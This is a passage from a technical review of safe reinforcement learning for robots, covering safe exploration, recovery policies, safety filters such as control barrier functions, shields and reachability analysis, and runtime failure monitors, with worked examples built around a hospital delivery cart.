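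A four-legged robot, for example, might stand at the top of a staircase it has never used. It estimates a 60% chance that the steps have enough grip for it to climb back up, and δ is 0.95, so the condition rules out walking to the bottom. The condition does allow the robot to put its front feet on the first step while its back feet stay on the landing, because it can pull itself back from there on any surface. In this example, its front feet never slip during this retreat if the grip is good, and slip nine times in ten if it is poor. One retreat without slipping raises the probability of good grip to 94%, and a second raises it to 99%, so the robot may now go down. It has learned about the lower steps without visiting them, because it expects them to resemble the top one. Moldovan and Abbeel consider this kind of inference critical for safety.

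They also explain why two simpler conditions fail. The first lists the safe places and forbids the rest, but whether a place is safe depends on the policy. If walking along the edge of the top step carries a 1% chance of a fall, a robot that does it once is fairly safe, but one that does it 100 times has a 63% chance of falling. The second requires only that some way back exists. Suppose one of two doors at the bottom of the stairs leads to a lift and the other locks behind the robot. A way back always exists, but a robot that cannot tell the doors apart finds it only half the time. Their condition therefore requires a single return policy for all the possible worlds.

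The condition does not necessarily rule out harm done before the robot returns. A robot could slide down the stairs, knock somebody over and climb back up, and it would still have returned to where it started. If the state includes the health of the people on the stairs, no policy can restore the original state after an injury, so the condition rules out the slide. But then the designer has to model the people. Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is also NP-hard in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel used a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, and tested it on simulated maps of up to 50 by 100 squares.

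### Enlarging a safe region

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) kept the requirement that the machine be able to return, and added a statistical model that predicts which unvisited places are safe. It used the example of a rover exploring an unknown map from starting points known to be safe. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) extended this approach to machines whose position and speed vary continuously.

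Their proof of safety relies on a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns every state x a number v(x) that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. It works like height in a bowl. If f gives the next state, the policy π goes downhill when

v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x).

If this holds at every state with v(x) ≤ c except the goal, the machine can never leave that set of states, because v would have to increase for it to do so. It eventually settles at the goal. Engineers call such a set a *region of attraction*.

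The machine's real dynamics, f, are partly unknown. Berkenkamp and colleagues start from an approximate physical model and learn its errors with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that gives a prediction and a margin of error for every input. The margin is narrow near past measurements and wide far from them. The downhill test then has to hold even for the worst outcome within the margin:

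v(μ(x,a)) + Lβσ(x,a) < v(x).

Here μ is the predicted next state after action a, σ is the uncertainty of that prediction, β sets how many multiples of σ the margin covers, and L is the steepest slope of v. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Engineers supply a policy that is safe in some small region.
2. The algorithm improves the policy using the current model of the dynamics.
3. It finds the largest c for which the new policy passes the downhill test at every state with v(x) ≤ c.
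4. Within this region, it picks the state and action whose outcome is most uncertain, out of those whose worst outcome still lies inside the region.
5. The machine goes to that state, takes the action and records the result.
6. The new measurement narrows the margins, and the algorithm repeats from step 2, usually with a larger region.

The cart can do something similar with its speed. Suppose it knows only that the friction coefficient is at least 0.1, so it can certainly stop within 0.6 m from 1.08 m/s. It brakes hard from that speed and measures the stopping distance to within 8 cm. Since stopping distance grows with the square of speed, a worst-case distance of d from speed v means that it can stop within 0.6 m from v√(0.6/d). If the true coefficient is 0.5, the tests go like this:

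| Speed tested | Measured distance | Worst case | Highest speed now known to be safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.08 m/s | 0.12 m | 0.20 m | 1.88 m/s |
| 1.88 m/s | 0.36 m | 0.44 m | 2.19 m/s |
| 2.19 m/s | 0.49 m | 0.57 m | 2.25 m/s |

Further tests approach 2.26 m/s, a little below the true limit of 2.43 m/s. The cart only tries speeds it has already shown to be safe. But this only works if the floor is the same everywhere. If the next ward has a soapy floor, the cart could hit somebody there while travelling at a speed the table lists as safe.

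Berkenkamp and colleagues state that safe learning of this kind is impossible in general without further assumptions. They assume that the dynamics change gradually from state to state, that the margins of error are reliable, and that a safe initial policy exists. The first assumption fails at the edge of a puddle, where the dynamics change abruptly.

The method was tested on a simulated pendulum that a weak motor had to balance upright. The initial physical model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements the safe region had grown considerably, and the pendulum never fell during learning. To speed up learning, the experiment used narrower margins than the theory requires, which weakened the guarantee. The method checks a grid of states, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, a pendulum's angle and speed make 10,000 points, while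 the twelve joint angles of a four-legged robot would make 10²⁴.

### A learner and a recovery policy

Google's robotics researchers took a more practical approach in 2022. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, let a *learner policy* practise on a real robot while a *recovery policy* stood by to catch it. Yang (2022), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, compares the recovery policy to training wheels on a child's bicycle. The two policies share control like this:

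1. Engineers define a *trigger set* of states in which the robot is close to falling but can still recover, for example when it tilts by more than 15° or moves sideways faster than 0.5 m/s.
2. The learner controls the robot until the robot enters the trigger set.
3. The recovery policy takes over and steadies the robot.
4. An approximate physical model predicts what would happen if the learner took over again. If the robot would stay out of the trigger set for the next few steps, the learner gets control back.
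5. The learner loses reward for every step on which the recovery policy had to act, so it gradually learns to avoid needing help.

The real robot was a Unitree A1, which weighs 12.7 kg:

| Skill | Practice time | Falls | Share of steps under recovery control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking with less energy | 45 minutes | 0 | From 20% to nearly 0% |
| Walking with the feet close together | 29 minutes | 0 | 6.8% at the start |
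| Balancing on two legs | 28 minutes | 4 | From 82.5% to 67.5% |

The robot learned to walk with 34% less energy and to place its feet 41% closer together than in its normal gait. With ordinary methods, the robot fell too often to complete even the ten runs needed for one update.

These counts are impressive for a legged robot, but they depended heavily on conventional engineering. The prediction in step 4 took too much computation for the real robot, so the researchers switched it off and let the recovery policy act for a second at a time. The recovery policy on the real robot was a model predictive controller that they had tuned in simulation, which worked better there than a neural network. They had also adjusted the trigger set beforehand by running random actions on the robot. In simulation, where the prediction was on, the robot still fell 335 times while learning to walk with its feet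 close together. Looking twice as far ahead cut this to 204 falls, but led to more interventions and slightly less reward. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery policy sometimes fails to save the robot.

### Combining the two in 2026

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combined a model of uncertainty with a policy that can take over, and tested the result on hardware. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy from simulation or recorded data. Several neural networks learn the machine's dynamics, and their disagreement measures the uncertainty. Before each action, SOOPER adds up

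cost so far + pessimistic future cost,

where the future cost assumes that the machine takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over.

For example, suppose the budget is 0.05 collisions per trip, with 0.01 used so far and 0.02 predicted for the rest of the trip. If the uncertainty adds 0.03, the total is 0.06, which is over budget, so the cautious policy takes over. Once more data has reduced the uncertainty to 0.01, the total is 0.04 and the machine may try the action. This way, the set of permitted actions grows without anyone calculating a safe region on a grid.

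The learner practises risky behaviour inside the learned model. A simulated trip ends as soon as the cautious policy would have taken over, and the learner then gets the reward the cautious policy would be expected to collect. This encourages safe behaviour that outperforms the cautious policy. The learner also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, which helps collect the data the model lacks.

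The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control decisions a second. In five training runs, the car ended with roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within its safety budget throughout. This is stronger evidence than the simulated pendulum because the car had real delays and noise. But the budget again limits an average cost, and the theorem assumes the cautious policy is already safe. A cart in a busy hospital needs limits on the risk in particular states and a way to learn without resets between attempts, both of which Wendl and colleagues list as open problems.

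Other methods extend the idea of starting from a safe region or replace it with simpler rules. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) explores outwards from an initial safe region when the same action can have different outcomes, and includes tests on real hardware. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) protects a robot with fixed geometric limits. When the robot stops making progress, it replays a successful part of a human demonstration. Geometric limits are easy to check and don't depend on a learned model, but they protect only against dangers that somebody can describe as a shape in space.

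### Robots that improve at real jobs

The largest practical gains have come from work with much less theory about safety. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a vision-language-action model on espresso making, laundry folding and box assembly. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe the method, which starts from a model that can already do these jobs fairly well:

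1. The robot attempts the job many times. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. Using these predictions, the software labels each action as better or worse than a threshold. It labels human corrections as good.
4. The model trains on all the data together with the labels. In use, it receives the "good" label and produces the kind of action that goes with it.

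Practice on the robot more than doubled the number of successful jobs per hour on espresso and the hardest laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. In another test, the robot at first often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing the wrong way. Two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human corrections, raised its success rate to 97%.

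Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning While Deploying*, updated one shared policy while 16 two-armed robots used it to restock groceries, pack shoes, and make tea, juice and cocktails. Four hours of practice, or about 60 robot-hours, brought the average score to 0.95. On the long jobs, which take three to five minutes, the average reached 0.91, compared with 0.68 for a policy that had learned only from demonstrations. The scores give half credit for steps that needed a second try, so 0.91 is not a 91% success rate.

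More robots also make learning faster. *SOP* (2026) compared one, two and four robots in sessions of up to three hours and found that learning speed rose roughly in proportion to the number of robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) described shared learning across 96 robots.

These projects relied mainly on people to prevent harm. Operators intervened when they judged it necessary, and people reset the scene. Amin and colleagues call their approach to exploration "relatively naïve" because new behaviour comes from randomness in the policy and from human corrections. They consider this reasonable when the initial policy already takes sensible actions. The robots' arms were also on a fixed mount, and most failures in box assembly were timeouts.

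Neither reward separately penalizes unsafe movements. Physical Intelligence's reward depends on time and failure, and Wang and colleagues give a reward of 1 for finishing the job and 0 otherwise. Their robots cut fruit and pour hot water. If a robot splashes somebody but still serves the tea, it gets the full reward unless a person marks the attempt as a failure. Although the higher scores are therefore good evidence that robots can learn useful work from practice, they are weak evidence that practice makes them safer.

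Human supervision also suits these jobs better than the cart. If an operator takes a moment to reach the controls, a half-folded shirt is unharmed, but a moving cart could hit someone in that time.

### Freezing or adapting

Makers can avoid the risks of exploration in customers' buildings by freezing the policy before sale, but the machine and its surroundings will change. Wang and colleagues write that real-world use "is not a fixed test distribution", and that collecting data, retraining and releasing a new version is a slow way to adapt.

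How quickly a frozen policy becomes dangerous depends on its safety margin. If the cart drives at 2.43 m/s on a dry floor, any loss of braking power leaves it unable to stop within 0.6 m. At 2 m/s it needs only 0.41 m, so it can lose 32% of its braking power first. If the brakes lose 1% of their original power a month, that takes 32 months, so a yearly brake check is enough. Many kinds of wear are like this, and replacing a part is usually safer than teaching a policy to compensate for it. Maintenance doesn't help when the hospital opens a new ward with different floors and doors.

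A learning policy can adapt to such changes, but it can also become less cautious when rare hazards are missing from its recent data. Suppose somebody steps out in front of the cart on one trip in 1,000, and the designer has set the collision penalty at 10,000, which makes 2.43 m/s better than 3 m/s. If the cart makes 200 trips a week and retrains only on those, then in 82% of weeks nobody steps out, and the data favour driving at 3 m/s. Keeping old data reduces this problem, and both Physical Intelligence and Wang and colleagues do so.

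Even when training includes old data, an update can make a robot perform worse. In box assembly, the number of boxes per hour fell after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second. Amin and colleagues retrain from the original model in each round, because its behaviour can drift if the latest version is retrained repeatedly.

After each update, the machine runs a different controller from the one the maker tested. Wang and colleagues' robots received a new policy every 50 training steps. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, robots on the same job may run different versions at the same time, so after an accident, investigators would first have to find out which version was running. Rapid updates also leave too little time to retest each version. Boston Dynamics' test robots walk about 2,000 hours a week, so if Spot's policy changed every night, each version would get about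 290 hours of testing, during which it might fall once or not at all.

Companies have begun to sell robots that learn on site. Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026) describes robots that workers can teach by showing them a task, then watching and correcting them on the spot. This is attractive for a small factory that changes its products often and has no robot programmers. But the person who last changed the robot's behaviour may know a lot about the product and little about robot safety.

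The case for freezing the policy is stronger for machines that move quickly among patients or shoppers. The maker can still learn from the fleet's data, as Boston Dynamics does with Spot's falls, and release a new version after testing it. Learning on the machine makes more sense where a mistake would ruin only a shirt or a cardboard box.

The cart could also adapt by slowing down as soon as its wheels slip, but exceed the tested speed limit only after the maker has approved it. This works because driving slowly is nearly always safer for a cart. There is no such simple rule for a humanoid, since a slower step can also make it fall.

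## Safety filters and monitors that can overrule the policy

Engineers can make the cart slow down when its wheels slip without relying on the policy to learn this. They can put the rule in a *safety filter*, a separate component that checks each action the policy proposes and replaces it if it would lead to an unsafe state. The policy can then remain a neural network that nobody fully understands, but the filter must be simple enough to check, and its assumptions about the floor, the brakes and the people nearby must be correct.

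### A trusted controller in reserve

Control engineers had this idea long before deep reinforcement learning. In 1998, Seto, Krogh and colleagues described the *Simplex architecture*, which lets engineers upgrade the control software of a running system without trusting the new version. The new controller normally runs the system. An older, simpler one stands by as the *backup controller*, and a switch gives the backup control before the system leaves the region from which it can recover. A bug in the new software then reduces performance but does not make the system unsafe. A learned policy can take the place of the new software, much as the learner did in Google's experiments with a recovery policy.

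A *shield* limits the policy's choices in advance instead of taking over later. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a mechanism that prevents an agent from executing unsafe actions. A shield typically uses a model to work out which actions are acceptable in each state, and the policy chooses among those. For example, when a bed is coming out of a lift, a shield could rule out driving past the doors but let the cart wait or turn back.

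### The smallest correction

Speeds and steering angles vary continuously, so a filter cannot list them all. A common tool for such actions is the *control barrier function*, written h(x), which gives the safety margin in state x. It is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. For the cart, h can be the distance to the nearest person. The filter limits how fast this margin may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

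where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The closer the machine gets to the boundary, the more slowly it must approach, and at the boundary the margin may not shrink at all. A machine that starts in a safe state and always meets this condition therefore stays safe.

Suppose that the state changes at a rate of f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command. The condition is then

∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u + αh(x) ≥ 0.

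The first term is how the margin changes without any command, and the second is what the command adds. With a = ∇h(x)·g(x) and b = ∇h(x)·f(x) + αh(x), this is simply a·u + b ≥ 0. If the machine can carry out any command, the permitted command closest to the policy's own is

u_safe = u_policy + a × max(0, −(a·u_policy + b)) / ‖a‖².

If the policy's command already meets the condition, the correction is zero. Otherwise, the filter moves the command just far enough to meet it.

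Suppose the cart could change speed instantly. Its distance to a person standing still would then shrink at the commanded speed, so a = −1 and b = αh. With α = 4 per second and a person 0.5 m ahead, b is 2. If the policy requests 3 m/s, a·u + b is −1, so the filter lowers the speed to 2 m/s. It would leave a request for 1.5 m/s unchanged.

### Safe now but unable to stop

A real cart can't change speed instantly. With α = 4, this filter doesn't intervene on a cart moving at 3 m/s until it is 0.75 m from the person. But on a dry floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the cart needs 0.92 m to stop, so it hits the person at about 1.3 m/s, even though every command up to the moment of intervention met the condition.

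A better filter checks whether the machine could still recover. Engineers choose a backup manoeuvre, such as braking. For each proposed action, the filter predicts what would happen if the machine took the action and then carried out the manoeuvre. It approves the action only if the machine would stay safe throughout and end in a safe state. For the cart, the braking distance, v²/(2μg), must be no more than the distance to the nearest person. If the filter rejects the next action, the cart can still carry out the manoeuvre checked one step earlier.

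*Reachability analysis* doesn't fix the manoeuvre in advance. It calculates the states from which the worst possible disturbances can force a failure within a given time, even if the controller does its best. The value of a state is

V(x) = max over controls of [ min over disturbances of (smallest safety margin on the way) ].

The filter lets the policy act while V is positive. Otherwise, it takes over with the control that does most to avoid failure. This lets the policy act in more situations than a braking test would, because reachability analysis counts a situation as safe if the cart can't stop in time for a person but can steer around them.

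The disadvantage is the amount of computation required. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) computes the exact solution for an aircraft problem with three variables on a grid of 81 points per variable, or about 530,000 points in total. The same grid for a drone with 13 variables would have about 6 × 10²⁴ points. Engineers therefore often train a neural network to approximate V, which means the filter itself contains a learned component.

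### SAFTER

*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, October 2026) builds a backup test into both the training and the use of a navigation policy for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The policy chooses the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds ten times a second, and a separate, frozen walking policy converts these into leg movements. A laser scanner measures the distance to obstacles up to 5 m away in 120 directions.

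The filter works as follows:

1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The filter predicts a stop in which the commanded speeds fall to zero.
3. At 20 moments over the next four seconds, it calculates the margin between the robot's outline and each scanned point, which makes 2,400 checks.
4. At the end of the stop, it requires an extra 0.6 m of clearance, and more if the robot would still be moving.
5. It merges these margins with the robot's current safety margins and its speed limits into one number.
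6. If the proposed command would make this number shrink too fast, the filter applies the smallest correction that prevents it.

To merge margins c₁, c₂ and so on, SAFTER uses a smooth version of the minimum:

−(1/κ) log( e^(−κc₁) + e^(−κc₂) + … ).

The merged margin is never larger than the smallest individual margin, so if it is positive, all the margins are. With κ = 50, for example, margins of 0.30 and 0.32 merge to 0.294. Merging leaves a single condition on the command, which the correction formula can solve directly. In a timing test on a fast graphics card, SAFTER took 2.5 milliseconds, while a filter that enforced all the conditions separately took 31 milliseconds. For 100 robots at once, as in simulated training, SAFTER still took 2.5 milliseconds, while the other filter took 2.5 seconds.

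Cinun and Hu trained the policy on five simulated maps with round obstacles, then tested it on three new ones. The low-shift map had more obstacles and swapped the start and goal areas. The medium-shift map had narrower passages, and the high-shift map had tighter gaps and obstacles of new sizes and shapes. They also ran a real Go2 on two indoor layouts, 30 times on each. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal:

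| Method | Low shift | Medium shift | High shift | Real map 1 | Real map 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 34.2% | 20.8% | 17.4% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Filter for current safety only | 69.0% | 48.4% | 33.8% | 56.7% | 16.7% |
| SAFTER | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Same backup test, slower calculation | 99.4% | 75.0% | 67.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

The backup test clearly helps, since both methods that use it did much better than the filter for current safety in all three simulated tests. The slower version did better than SAFTER on the high-shift map, so the benefit doesn't depend on SAFTER's faster calculation. The real-world results are less certain because there were few trials. On the first map, SAFTER succeeded 22 times and the best competing method 19 times, a difference that could easily be chance. On the second map, SAFTER succeeded 23 times and the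 best competing method five times.

The extra caution makes SAFTER slower. On the low-shift map, its successful trips took about 31 seconds, compared with 14 seconds for SEA-Nav, a rival method that succeeded 93.8% of the time there.

SAFTER has a safety theorem, but on the high-shift map the robot still hit something or fell in 38.6% of runs. The theorem covers a simplified robot that follows its speed commands exactly, among stationary obstacles that the latest scan has detected. It also assumes that the filter makes corrections continuously, but the real filter updates ten times a second. The theorem therefore doesn't cover hidden corners, stumbles or collisions between updates.

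The filter's model of stopping is also optimistic. In the model, the commanded speed falls by 63% every eighth of a second, so a robot moving at 2 m/s would stop within 0.25 m on any floor. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a sliding body needs 0.41 m to stop. The extra clearance covers this difference, but it is not enough for the 2.04 m needed on a soapy floor. Cinun and Hu varied the obstacles in their simulated tests, but not the floor.

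One experiment shows how much the robot's safety depends on the policy as well as the filter. When the filter corrects a command, training has to account for how a change in the policy's request would change the executed action. If the cart's policy requests 3 m/s and the filter allows only 2 m/s, requesting 3.1 m/s makes no difference. SAFTER calculates this effect exactly. For comparison, Cinun and Hu trained a policy as if the correction passed every change through, so that requesting 3.1 m/s appeared to make the cart faster. With the same filter, success on the high-shift map fell from 61.4% to 6.2%.

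The worse policy crashed or fell in 93.8% of runs on that map, so the filter did not guarantee safety there. A guarantee would have prevented the crashes, though the policy might still have been slow or got stuck. The good policy reached its goal in 95.1% of runs on the training maps without the filter, compared with 99.7% with it. Much of SAFTER's benefit therefore comes from training the policy to avoid situations in which the filter has to intervene.

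Removing the policy's penalty for needing the filter raised success to 76.2% on the high-shift map but lowered it to 95.6% on the low-shift map.

### When the filter's model is wrong

A filter can also fail under distribution shift. If the cart's filter assumes a friction coefficient of 0.4 and the nearest person is 1 m ahead, it allows a speed of up to √(2 × 0.4 × 9.81 × 1), or 2.80 m/s. If the real coefficient is 0.1, the cart needs 4 m to stop from that speed and hits the person at 2.4 m/s. Even a policy trained on thousands of slippery floors will drive as fast as the filter allows if the reward favours speed and training relies on the filter to prevent collisions.

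The designer can assume a more slippery floor, but that slows the cart everywhere:

| Friction the filter assumes | Speed allowed with 1 m of clearance | Time for 60 m | Distance needed if the friction is 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 2.80 m/s | 21 s | 4 m |
| 0.2 | 1.98 m/s | 30 s | 2 m |
| 0.1 | 1.40 m/s | 43 s | 1 m |

The speed limit must also allow for delays. If the filter checks the cart only every 0.1 s, the cart may travel for that long before it starts to brake, which lowers the limit at friction 0.4 from 2.80 to 2.44 m/s.

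#### Learned reachability filters

Givens and colleagues tested how well learned reachability filters prevent collisions. An earlier method, DeepReach, trains a network to satisfy the equation that defines V, and penalizes errors in both directions equally. But if the estimate of V is too high, the filter may treat an unsafe state as safe, while an estimate that is too low only makes it more cautious. ConDR therefore trains the network to keep a margin of ε on the cautious side. These are the shares of simulated runs that ended in a collision:

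| System | Variables | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One aircraft chasing another | 3 | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Same chase, described with more variables | 6 | 14.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Three vehicles avoiding each other | 9 | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Drone avoiding a cylinder | 13 | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

Givens and colleagues confirmed that every starting position in the two chase tests was safe, so a perfect filter would have prevented all the collisions. In the other two tests, failure may have been unavoidable from some starting positions.

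They then made the pursuing aircraft faster than the filter's model assumed and the fleeing one slower. The collision rate stayed steady until the mismatch in speed was about as large as ε, then rose. With ε = 0.02, as in the chases above, the filter could tolerate an error of only about 2%. Training with a larger ε, up to 0.10, increased the tolerance but made the filter's map of unsafe states steadily less accurate. Errors in a product can be much larger than this. For example, a filter that assumes friction of 0.4 overestimates the braking on a soapy floor by a factor of four.

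An overly cautious filter can also be unsafe. Part of ConDR's training prevents the network from classifying everything as unsafe. In one test without this part, the network did classify everything as unsafe, and the aircraft collided in 35% of chases, about twice as often as with no filter. The filter was steering all the time, probably with little information about which direction was safe.

#### Overrides that absorb the error

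Some filters cope with much larger errors. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, trained policies to balance simulated machines, including a pendulum and a pole on a cart, while updating their commands as rarely as possible. Before each action, an override predicts the angle at the next update:

next angle = angle + τ × angular speed + ½τ² × angular acceleration,

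where τ is the time until that update. If the prediction exceeds a limit, a conventional controller takes over and updates at the fastest rate. The limit is low enough that this backup still has power to spare.

When the pendulum was 30% lighter than the model assumed, the override acted on about 30% of steps, but all 100 test runs stayed stable. On the cart with the pole, it acted on 14% of steps, and the controller had to update about 1.6 times as often as usual. A conventional method that used the same model to choose its update times failed on both machines. An override can therefore compensate for a wrong model if it acts early and its backup is strong enough. On a soapy floor, the cart's only backup is braking, which the soap weakens.

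The override also worked better than a penalty. When Haroon and colleagues replaced the override with a penalty on the same condition, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, the selected policies had violation rates of up to 35% on a simulated drone.

The backup controller also needs checking. In a test with a more complicated drone, it updated every 0.04 seconds, but it needed an interval below about 0.037 seconds to be stable. Haroon and colleagues chose this case to see how the policy would perform without a valid guarantee. The policy flew well and never triggered the override, so the flights gave no evidence that the backup could have saved the drone.

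#### New policies and shared sensors

Changing the policy can invalidate a safety filter even if the environment stays the same. Engineers may set the filter's margin by measuring its prediction errors under one policy, but its predictions may be less accurate in the states a new policy reaches. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the error stayed within a fixed margin between 0.3% and 95% of the time, depending on the trained policy.

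An earlier version of the same paper reported no safety violations in a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart. On that task, the corrected evaluation found violations on about 14% of steps with the original learning method and none with the revised method. A maker that updates its policy therefore has to test the filter again, even if the filter's code hasn't changed.

In their survey of world models, Wang and colleagues warn that a filter can fail at the same time as the policy if both use the same corrupted camera images or the same map. If dirt makes the cart's only distance sensor read 1 m when the person is 0.7 m away, both the policy and the filter will stop the cart too late. A second sensor of a different type protects against this better than a second program that reads the first sensor.

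### Robust and adaptive filters

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues designed a shield for cases where the exact transition probabilities are unknown. They use data to build an uncertainty set of possible transition probabilities and require the policy to be safe under all of them. The shield keeps a budget for the remaining probability of failure and allows an action only if, in the worst case, the average budget needed afterwards is no more than the current budget.

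Suppose the cart has a failure budget of 1% and is about to enter a corridor where its chance of failure is 5% if the floor is wet and 0.5% if it is dry. If the hospital has enough data to establish that the floor is wet at most 10% of the time, the average chance of failure is at most 0.95% and the shield lets the cart in. If the hospital has less data and can only establish a limit of 20%, the average could be as high as 1.4% and the cart has to take another route.

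In simulated tests on media streaming and small grid games, including Pac-Man, these shields met the required safety level. Shields that used the single most likely value of each probability often fell short of that level when data were limited, although agents using them frequently earned more reward. The robust shields were restrictive at first but allowed more actions as the data grew. In one version of Pac-Man, the smallest data sets left too much uncertainty for the method to construct a shield.

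No amount of data can prove that an event never happens. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume they know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability any possible transition can have. The cart's maker would have to make a similar assumption about soapy floors before relying on a shield.

#### Adapting to the floor

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, instead let the shield adjust while the machine runs:

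1. A model estimates how the machine currently responds, which depends on friction, mass and other hidden properties, from its recent movements.
2. If no hazard is near, the policy acts without further checks.
3. Otherwise, the policy proposes several actions, and the model predicts the result of each.
4. The shield subtracts a margin for prediction error from each predicted clearance.
5. It picks at random from the best actions that still have positive clearance. If there are none, it takes the action with the best score.

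The margin comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one. For a failure rate of 2%, the basic version uses the 98th smallest of the last 99 errors as the margin. The failure rate is guaranteed only if past and future errors are statistically alike. Kwon and colleagues use a version that keeps adjusting the margin, so it can widen if errors grow.

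The researchers tested the method on simulated robots whose hidden properties fell outside the training range, with more obstacles than in training. Combined with a training method that discourages risky actions, the shield kept violations low while the robots still did their tasks well. Hazards triggered its full check on 7% to 29% of steps, and episodes took 5% to 45% longer to compute.

The theorem is weaker than these results may suggest. Even if a safe action always exists, the theorem allows up to 2% of steps to be unsafe, or six steps on the cart's 30-second trip. Like other forms of online adaptation, the shield also needs evidence that the floor has changed. Kwon and colleagues warn of false confidence if the model's training data cover extreme conditions poorly.

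#### Looking further ahead

How far ahead a filter looks also affects how cautious it is. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained several networks to predict whether a simulated Go2 robot would stay upright for a fixed number of steps. Their filter gives more weight to the more pessimistic networks. When they trained it on flat ground and tested it on uneven ground with stronger pushes, looking half a second ahead worked best. Looking one second ahead tended to make the robot overcautious, which lowered its return and sometimes made it fail more often.

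They also had to decide how the filter should behave when its networks disagree. A simple response is to correct the policy more strongly, but an uncertain filter may push it in the wrong direction. They therefore made the size of the correction proportional to

1/(‖a‖² + σ²/λ),

where a is the direction of the correction, σ is the disagreement and λ is a setting. If ‖a‖ and λ are both 1, a disagreement of 1 halves the correction. This limits the damage from a mistaken filter, but it also weakens the help in unfamiliar situations, where the policy may need it most. In simulation, the robot completed more runs than with an ordinary learned barrier function, so the compromise worked for the noise and pushes in those tests.

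### Monitors and false alarms

A filter needs a definition of danger, such as a limit on distance or angle. A *runtime monitor* can use a looser definition because it only checks for signs that the policy is failing or is outside its training conditions. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) distinguishes monitors that check explicit logical rules from those that use indirect signs, such as unusual states or a vision-language model's assessment.

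One sign is disagreement among several networks, which SOOPER uses to measure uncertainty. In Ju and colleagues' example run, peaks in disagreement coincided with sharp drops in predicted safety. But disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the networks share.

Data-density methods estimate how common the current observation was in training. One version, *random network distillation*, trains a network on the training data to copy the outputs of another network that has fixed random weights. The copy is accurate for familiar inputs and usually poor for new ones, so a large error suggests the input is unusual. FIPER, a monitor that *EgoOddball* (2026) describes, combines this error with a measure of the policy's uncertainty about its next few actions.

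However, a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs can misjudge danger. It may raise a false alarm at a shiny floor that is safe. A soapy floor may look ordinary, so a monitor that uses only the camera will not detect the hazard before the wheels slip.

#### Learned failure detectors

Some detectors learn from examples of success and failure. *RoboMonitor* (2026) estimates which phase of a task a robot is in, and whether it has failed or finished, using only camera images and the task instruction. It needs no access to the policy, so it can monitor robots with different controllers. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also predicts how the next action will change the risk, so the monitor can warn before the robot carries it out. Sentinel, described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), has separate detectors for two kinds of failure. One compares the policy's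 planned actions over time to detect erratic behaviour, and the other uses a vision-language model to detect a robot that moves steadily but makes no progress.

Other monitors read the policy's internal activity. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) explains that this can reveal a failure before it becomes visible, but engineers have to refit the monitor for each policy. A manufacturer that releases frequent updates may therefore have to retrain and retest the monitor each time.

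*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tested monitors of this kind in simulation and on a real robot running the vision-language-action model π0.5. On the real robot, the best type of monitor had an *AUROC* of 0.84 and a false alarm rate of 13%. AUROC is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would score 0.5. Both figures are very uncertain because there was so little real-robot data. The 95% interval for the AUROC runs from 0.64 to 1.00, and the false alarm rate comes from one false alarm in eight successful attempts. On one set of simulated tasks, every monitor had an AUROC of 1.00.

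A monitor's high score can also be misleading. A failed robot often keeps trying until time runs out, while a successful one finishes early, so a monitor can identify failures just by timing the run. *EgoOddball* cites a test in which a simple counter of the robot's action sequences achieved a perfect AUROC. Such a counter is useless as a warning because it indicates failure only after the robot has been failing for some time. When the same test compared only the early part of each run, the score of a monitor that tracks progress fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

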